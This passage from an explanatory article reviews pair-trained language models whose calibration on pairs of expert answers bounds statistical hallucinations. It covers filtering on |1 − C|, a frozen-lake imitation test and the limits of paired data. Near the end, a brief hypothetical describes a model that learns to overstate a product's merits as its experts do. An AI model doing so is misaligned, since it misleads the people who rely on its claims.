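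These values arise when the model makes an unlikely mistake in the first answer but would not repeat it in the second. A calibrated model would be equally accurate in both positions and would never produce a pair that cannot occur in the data. This model is miscalibrated on pairs that begin with a malformed answer, which were absent from its training data. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to make calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of texts. They reduced one source of mismatch by padding the first answer to a fixed length, so that the second always starts at the same position.

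A filter that withholds answers when 1 − C is too high would keep these mistakes, because 1 − C is far below zero for them. At the strictest settings, they would be almost all it kept. The researchers therefore filter on |1 − C|, which equals 1 − C for a calibrated model but is also high when C is far above 1. Answers with C between 1 and 2 were usually correct, while those with extremely large C were usually wrong.

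The repair can lead a filter to withhold true answers, because small calibration errors can push their C outside a narrow limit. For digit 236, "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" had a C of 1.2 and "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" had 0.93. A filter with a limit of 0.05 on |1 − C| would withhold both, although both are true and the model had learned the digit.

#### How well the filter worked

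Johnson and colleagues grouped the answers by C and found that, for values below 1, the share of hallucinations was usually at or slightly below 1 − C, as the bound predicts. The match is close partly because of the task. The bound is exact when a sentence is equally likely for every digit it is true of, and the grammar almost meets this condition. Real answers vary in style, which would make the bound looser.

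The researchers also ranked all the answers by |1 − C| and compared this with other rankings. Two of these used the answer's probability, either in total or averaged over its words. For another, they sampled 10 or 120 answers to the same question and favoured those whose meaning came up most often. Whatever share of answers they kept, ranking by |1 − C| gave a hallucination rate similar to or lower than that of the other rankings.

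Clustering by meaning also requires a way to decide which answers are equivalent. The researchers had an exact lookup table for this, which would not exist for ordinary text. C doesn't require a table, but it requires a model trained on pairs of answers.

### Imitating experts who can see a hazard

In the last experiment, the answers are paths through a grid. An agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a three-by-three frozen lake, one square of which is unsafe in each episode. Going straight across the middle earns 20 points, and walking around the lake earns 19. The simulated experts always know which square is unsafe and never step on it, but otherwise choose their paths with some randomness.

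Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to imitate pairs of expert paths. In half of the examples, they hid the location of the unsafe square from the model. A model that only imitates the experts learns how often they take each path on average. Since the experts often cross the lake, the model does too, even when the location of the unsafe square is hidden. Every crossing in its training data was safe, so the data give no indication that the model's own crossings may be unsafe.

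Training on pairs makes it possible to detect that the model is missing information, because both experts in a pair face the same unsafe square. If one expert crosses a square, that square must be safe, so the other is more likely to cross it too. If the two paths came from episodes with different unsafe squares, the first would not help the model predict the second, and the model would treat the hidden hazard as ordinary variation among experts.

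The size of the effect follows from the hallucination bound. Suppose each of the nine squares is equally likely to be unsafe. A path that touches even one square has a true probability of zero in at least one case out of nine, so in a calibrated model its C is at most 8/9, or 0.89. A straight crossing touches three squares, so its C is at most 0.67. A limit of 0.05 on |1 − C| therefore rules out every path over the lake when the hazard is hidden.

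In the paper's examples, the trained model behaved accordingly. With the unsafe square hidden, rejection sampling discarded the paths across the lake and kept those around it. For top-1 search, the researchers drew 6,400 paths and chose the most probable one within the limit. This path also went around the lake. With the unsafe square visible, C was much higher for similar crossings, and the most probable path went safely over the ice. Even then, the limit occasionally rejected safe paths.

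The evidence consists of plots of sampled paths. Johnson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They do not report how often the agent stepped on the unsafe square with or without the filter, so the size of the safety gain is unknown.

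## What the method needs, and what it can say about honesty

In the frozen-lake task, Johnson and colleagues could generate as many pairs of expert paths as they wanted. Outside a simulation, someone has to ask two people the same question, and how they do this determines what the model's uncertainty means.

### Where the pairs come from

The two answers must come from the same distribution and be independent given the question. The simplest way to ensure this is to pick two people at random and ask them separately. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a randomised controlled trial, where assigning a treatment at random lets researchers estimate its average effect without assumptions about how it works. Picking the answerers at random likewise lets researchers separate the two kinds of uncertainty without assumptions about the form of p(y|x). Researchers who take pairs from existing records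 must justify independence some other way. Replies on a web forum, for instance, are not independent if later writers have read the earlier ones.

Anything the answerers share counts as part of the question x, even if the model isn't given it. If two radiologists have read a patient's chart, the chart belongs to x, and a model given only the scan has epistemic uncertainty about the chart's contents. Aleatoric uncertainty covers whatever varies independently from one answerer to the next.

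This choice can completely change the result. Suppose half of all people always answer "yes" to a question of taste and the other half "no". If each pair comes from two random people, the answers match half the time, so a calibrated model has a V of 0. If each pair comes from asking one person twice, the answers always match and V is 0.25. The question is then effectively "What does this person think?", and the model is not told who the person is. Johnson and colleagues see this as a strength, because the people who collect the data can specify by example what the model ought to know.

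Some questions cannot have a second answer. Each patient has only one outcome, so health outcomes can't provide pairs of answers, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital could collect two doctors' predictions for each patient instead, but a model trained on those would learn what doctors predict, which may differ from how often patients recover.

Even where pairs are possible, most existing datasets have one answer per question, as Foglia and colleagues note. With a fixed budget for answers, collecting two per question halves the number of questions. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to balance more answers per question against more questions.

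### Use with large language models

Johnson and colleagues reply that collecting paired data for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) may still be easier than applying other methods. Many of those methods depend on the network's architecture, while pair training changes only the training text. The researchers were optimistic that pair training would scale to large models but left testing this to future work. Their own language model had 19 million parameters, and it isn't clear whether anyone has since trained a large one on paired answers.

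Pairs are easier to get from another model than from experts. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that developers who train a small model to imitate a large one can sample as many independent answers from the large one as they like. The large model then replaces the experts, so a C of 1 means only that the small model has learned how often the large one gives that answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

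Two papers from 2024, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* and *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, describe tests that don't need pairs. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the second, which is by Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvari. Both tests put a candidate answer into the prompt of an ordinary language model and check whether the model repeats it. This resembles self-cheating, since a model that already knows the answer should be less influenced by the candidate.

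Pair training teaches the model how much one expert's answer should change its prediction of another's. The proof that V equals the squared error relies on this, so it does not carry over to the prompt-based tests. In ordinary text, a sentence may recur because someone quotes it, agrees with it or copies the page. A model that has learned these patterns may repeat a candidate answer in its prompt for reasons unrelated to what it does not know.

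Johnson and colleagues make a similar comparison with ZigZag, a 2022 method by Durasov and colleagues. ZigZag trains a network to predict the correct output both with and without that output as an extra input, and measures how much the prediction changes. It assumes each question has a single right output, so it doesn't account for aleatoric uncertainty.

### What two answers leave out

Pairs reveal only the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group. A batch where 39% of the coins never land heads and the rest land heads 82% of the time produces the same frequencies of pairs as the batch of 90% and 10% coins. A calibrated model therefore gives the same V of 0.16 and C of 0.61 for "heads" in both batches. But "heads" is a statistical hallucination for 39% of the coins in the new batch and for none in the original.

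A third flip distinguishes the two batches, because three heads come up 36.5% of the time in the original batch and 33.6% in the other. With three flips per coin, data from the original batch would rule out any share of coins that never land heads above 32%, but not 32% itself, because a mixture of 32% two-tailed, 32% two-headed and 36% fair coins gives the same three-flip frequencies as the original batch.

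Johnson and colleagues conjecture that this limit is general. Without assumptions about p(y|x), they suggest, k answers per question identify only the first k moments of the true probabilities (the k-th moment is the average of their k-th powers), so a valid interval must allow for every distribution that shares those moments. For yes-or-no answers within a single group, this follows because the chance of any sequence of k answers depends only on the first k moments. The conjecture concerns intervals that must hold for every possible process, and Barber's theorem covers the case of one answer.

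Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k answers give the first k moments for yes-or-no questions. Their larger target is higher-order calibration, in which the model reports the whole distribution of p(y|x) across each group, not just its mean and covariance. A model that is perfectly calibrated on sets of k answers comes within |Y|/(2√k) of this target, where |Y| is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the reported probabilities are then off by at most 1/(2√k) on average. This bound is 35 percentage points with two answers and 5 points with a hundred.

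More answers can also narrow the intervals. With exact moments and an even k, Ahdritz and colleagues obtain a half-width of

(c / α)^(1/k)

where c is the average k-th power of the distance from the mean and α is the permitted error rate. With k = 2 this is the interval from Chebyshev's inequality, which for the 90% and 10% coins was ±1.8 at 95% confidence. Four flips reduce it to ±0.85, which still excludes nothing. The interval does not exclude any values until there are fourteen flips per coin, when it falls just below ±0.5.

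Those extra answers require much more data when there are many labels. With ten labels, two answers can form 55 combinations (ignoring order) and five answers can form 2,002. By the sample-size formula in Ahdritz and colleagues, about 8,200 pairs per group are enough to bring the error in the distribution of pairs down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with about 278,000 sets per group for sets of five answers. For yes-or-no questions, k answers can form only k + 1 combinations, so the amount of data needed grows much more slowly.

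Whether two answers are enough depends on what is being measured. Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable a yes-or-no answer is. Its average depends only on the first two moments of p, so pairs suffice. That average is 0.36 for the batch of 90% and 10% coins and also for the batch that imitates it. Shannon entropy, the more common measure, averages 0.47 bits in the first batch and 0.41 in the second, so pairs do not determine its average. Ahdritz and colleagues show that it can still be approximated from finitely many answers, but the number needed grows as the permitted error shrinks.

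#### Measuring and repairing the calibration

Anyone who uses only pairs still has to check that the model is second-order calibrated. Ciosek and colleagues measure the miscalibration of a yes-or-no predictor as the average error in its mean plus the average error in its second moment. For a predictor with noise added, both their estimate from n pairs and their correction have an error of roughly 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. They prove that no method can improve on 1/√n by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the error of the check therefore takes about four times as many pairs. In their simulation with undertrained networks, the correction reduced miscalibration from 0.37 to 0.04.

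The researchers also tested whether the correction helps with a decision. They used 300 weather-sentiment tasks, each with votes from 20 crowdworkers, and tried to find the items on which two new workers would disagree. The 5% of items ranked highest contained 46.4 disagreements per 100 items with the full correction, 30.9 with only the mean corrected, and 49.8 when ranked by the true probabilities. The researchers built the model's scores so that neither the mean nor the uncertainty score was informative on its own, so the gain in an ordinary application could be smaller.

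Hoarau's proposed check for epistemic calibration needs only single answers, but it cannot replace pairs. Suppose a model reports two candidate probabilities, 30% and 70%, for every coin in the mixed batch. The model passes the check because the candidates average 50% and half of the flips are heads. But the candidates have a variance of 0.04, while the true probabilities have a variance of 0.16. Hoarau proves that the spread reported by an epistemically calibrated model gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

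### Matching the experts, being right and being honest

Even perfect second-order calibration shows only how well a model matches the people who supplied the answers. It does not show whether an answer is true or whether the speaker believes it.

As Johnson and colleagues note, "hallucination" often means a false factual claim, whereas a statistical hallucination can be true or false. The following cases show how C can diverge from truth in a calibrated model:

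| Answer | C | Would an expert ever give it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A myth that every expert repeats | 1 | Yes | No |
| The correction of that myth, which no expert gives | 0 | No | Yes |
| A falsehood that one expert in a hundred states, at a rate the model knows | 1 | Yes | No |
| A true statement in a style the model cannot predict | 0.61 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose every expert believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that has learned this gains nothing from seeing an expert say so, and C is 1. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the experts' mistake is part of the distribution that the model is supposed to match. Under the paper's definition, the true answer would count as a statistical hallucination because no expert would give it.

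The falsehood from one expert in a hundred also passes a filter on C, which only bounds the chance that no expert would give the answer. For short answers, a stricter rule is available. Johnson and colleagues prove that in a calibrated model the true share of experts who would give y is at or below

p1(y) − √( V · (1/β − 1) )

with probability at most β. If the model predicts 70% for "yes" and V is 0.001, this lower limit at 95% confidence is 56%. A system could answer only when the limit is above one half, which would exclude rare errors but not majority ones. For longer answers the rule fails, because any exact wording is rare even when every expert agrees on the facts.

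Style causes the opposite problem. Suppose experts reply "Yes" 90% of the time and "Yep" 10% of the time on some questions, with the proportions reversed on others. If the model knows that the answer is affirmative but can't tell which reply experts favor on a given question, C is 0.61, as it is for the mixed coins. A filter with a limit of 0.05 would withhold both replies, although neither is false. Methods that group sampled answers by meaning can ignore such differences.

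Pair training could do the same if someone labelled each answer by whether it makes a particular claim and trained the model to predict pairs of those labels. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar way to split a task with many labels into separate yes-or-no predictions. For text, this would require a reliable way to decide which claims an answer makes, which isn't needed to compute C on whole answers.

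#### What a system could do with C

A developer could still use C to decide when a model should answer and how much confidence it should report. In a calibrated model, the chance that at least some experts would give the answer is C or higher, so a system could report C as a lower limit on that chance. It should not present C as the chance that the answer is true.

C could also show which message should accompany a predicted 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. If C for "yes" is 1, doctors are evenly split on that scan, and the system could report this. If C is 0.5, doctors agree on each such scan, but the model cannot predict which answer they give. The system should then report that it doesn't know and that a doctor probably would.

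A natural test of abstention mixes questions that have answers with questions that have none. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes one with 100 factual questions and 100 prompts about things like nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. The test is for four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which should answer the factual questions correctly and abstain on the rest. Experts asked about a fictional disease would presumably say they had never heard of it, so an invented list of symptoms would be a statistical hallucination. But we could rely on C to detect it only if the training pairs included similar questions.

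Later training could also undo the calibration. Developers often train assistants further to give answers that score well on human ratings or other rewards, and this training may not keep the predictions for pairs accurate. They would then have to check C again on new pairs.

The method doesn't make the model's own statements honest. A separate procedure computes C from two probabilities, and nothing in pair training ties C to what the model writes about its confidence. If the experts in the training data all overstate a product's merits, even without believing what they say, a model can learn to do the same with a C of 1.

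Experts who know every digit of π they are asked about never reply "I don't know", so a calibrated imitator would never say it either. That reply would be honest for a model that has not learned the digit, but it counts as a statistical hallucination under the paper's definition. The admission of ignorance has to come from the rule that makes the system abstain when C is low, or from further training that teaches the model to report its own uncertainty.
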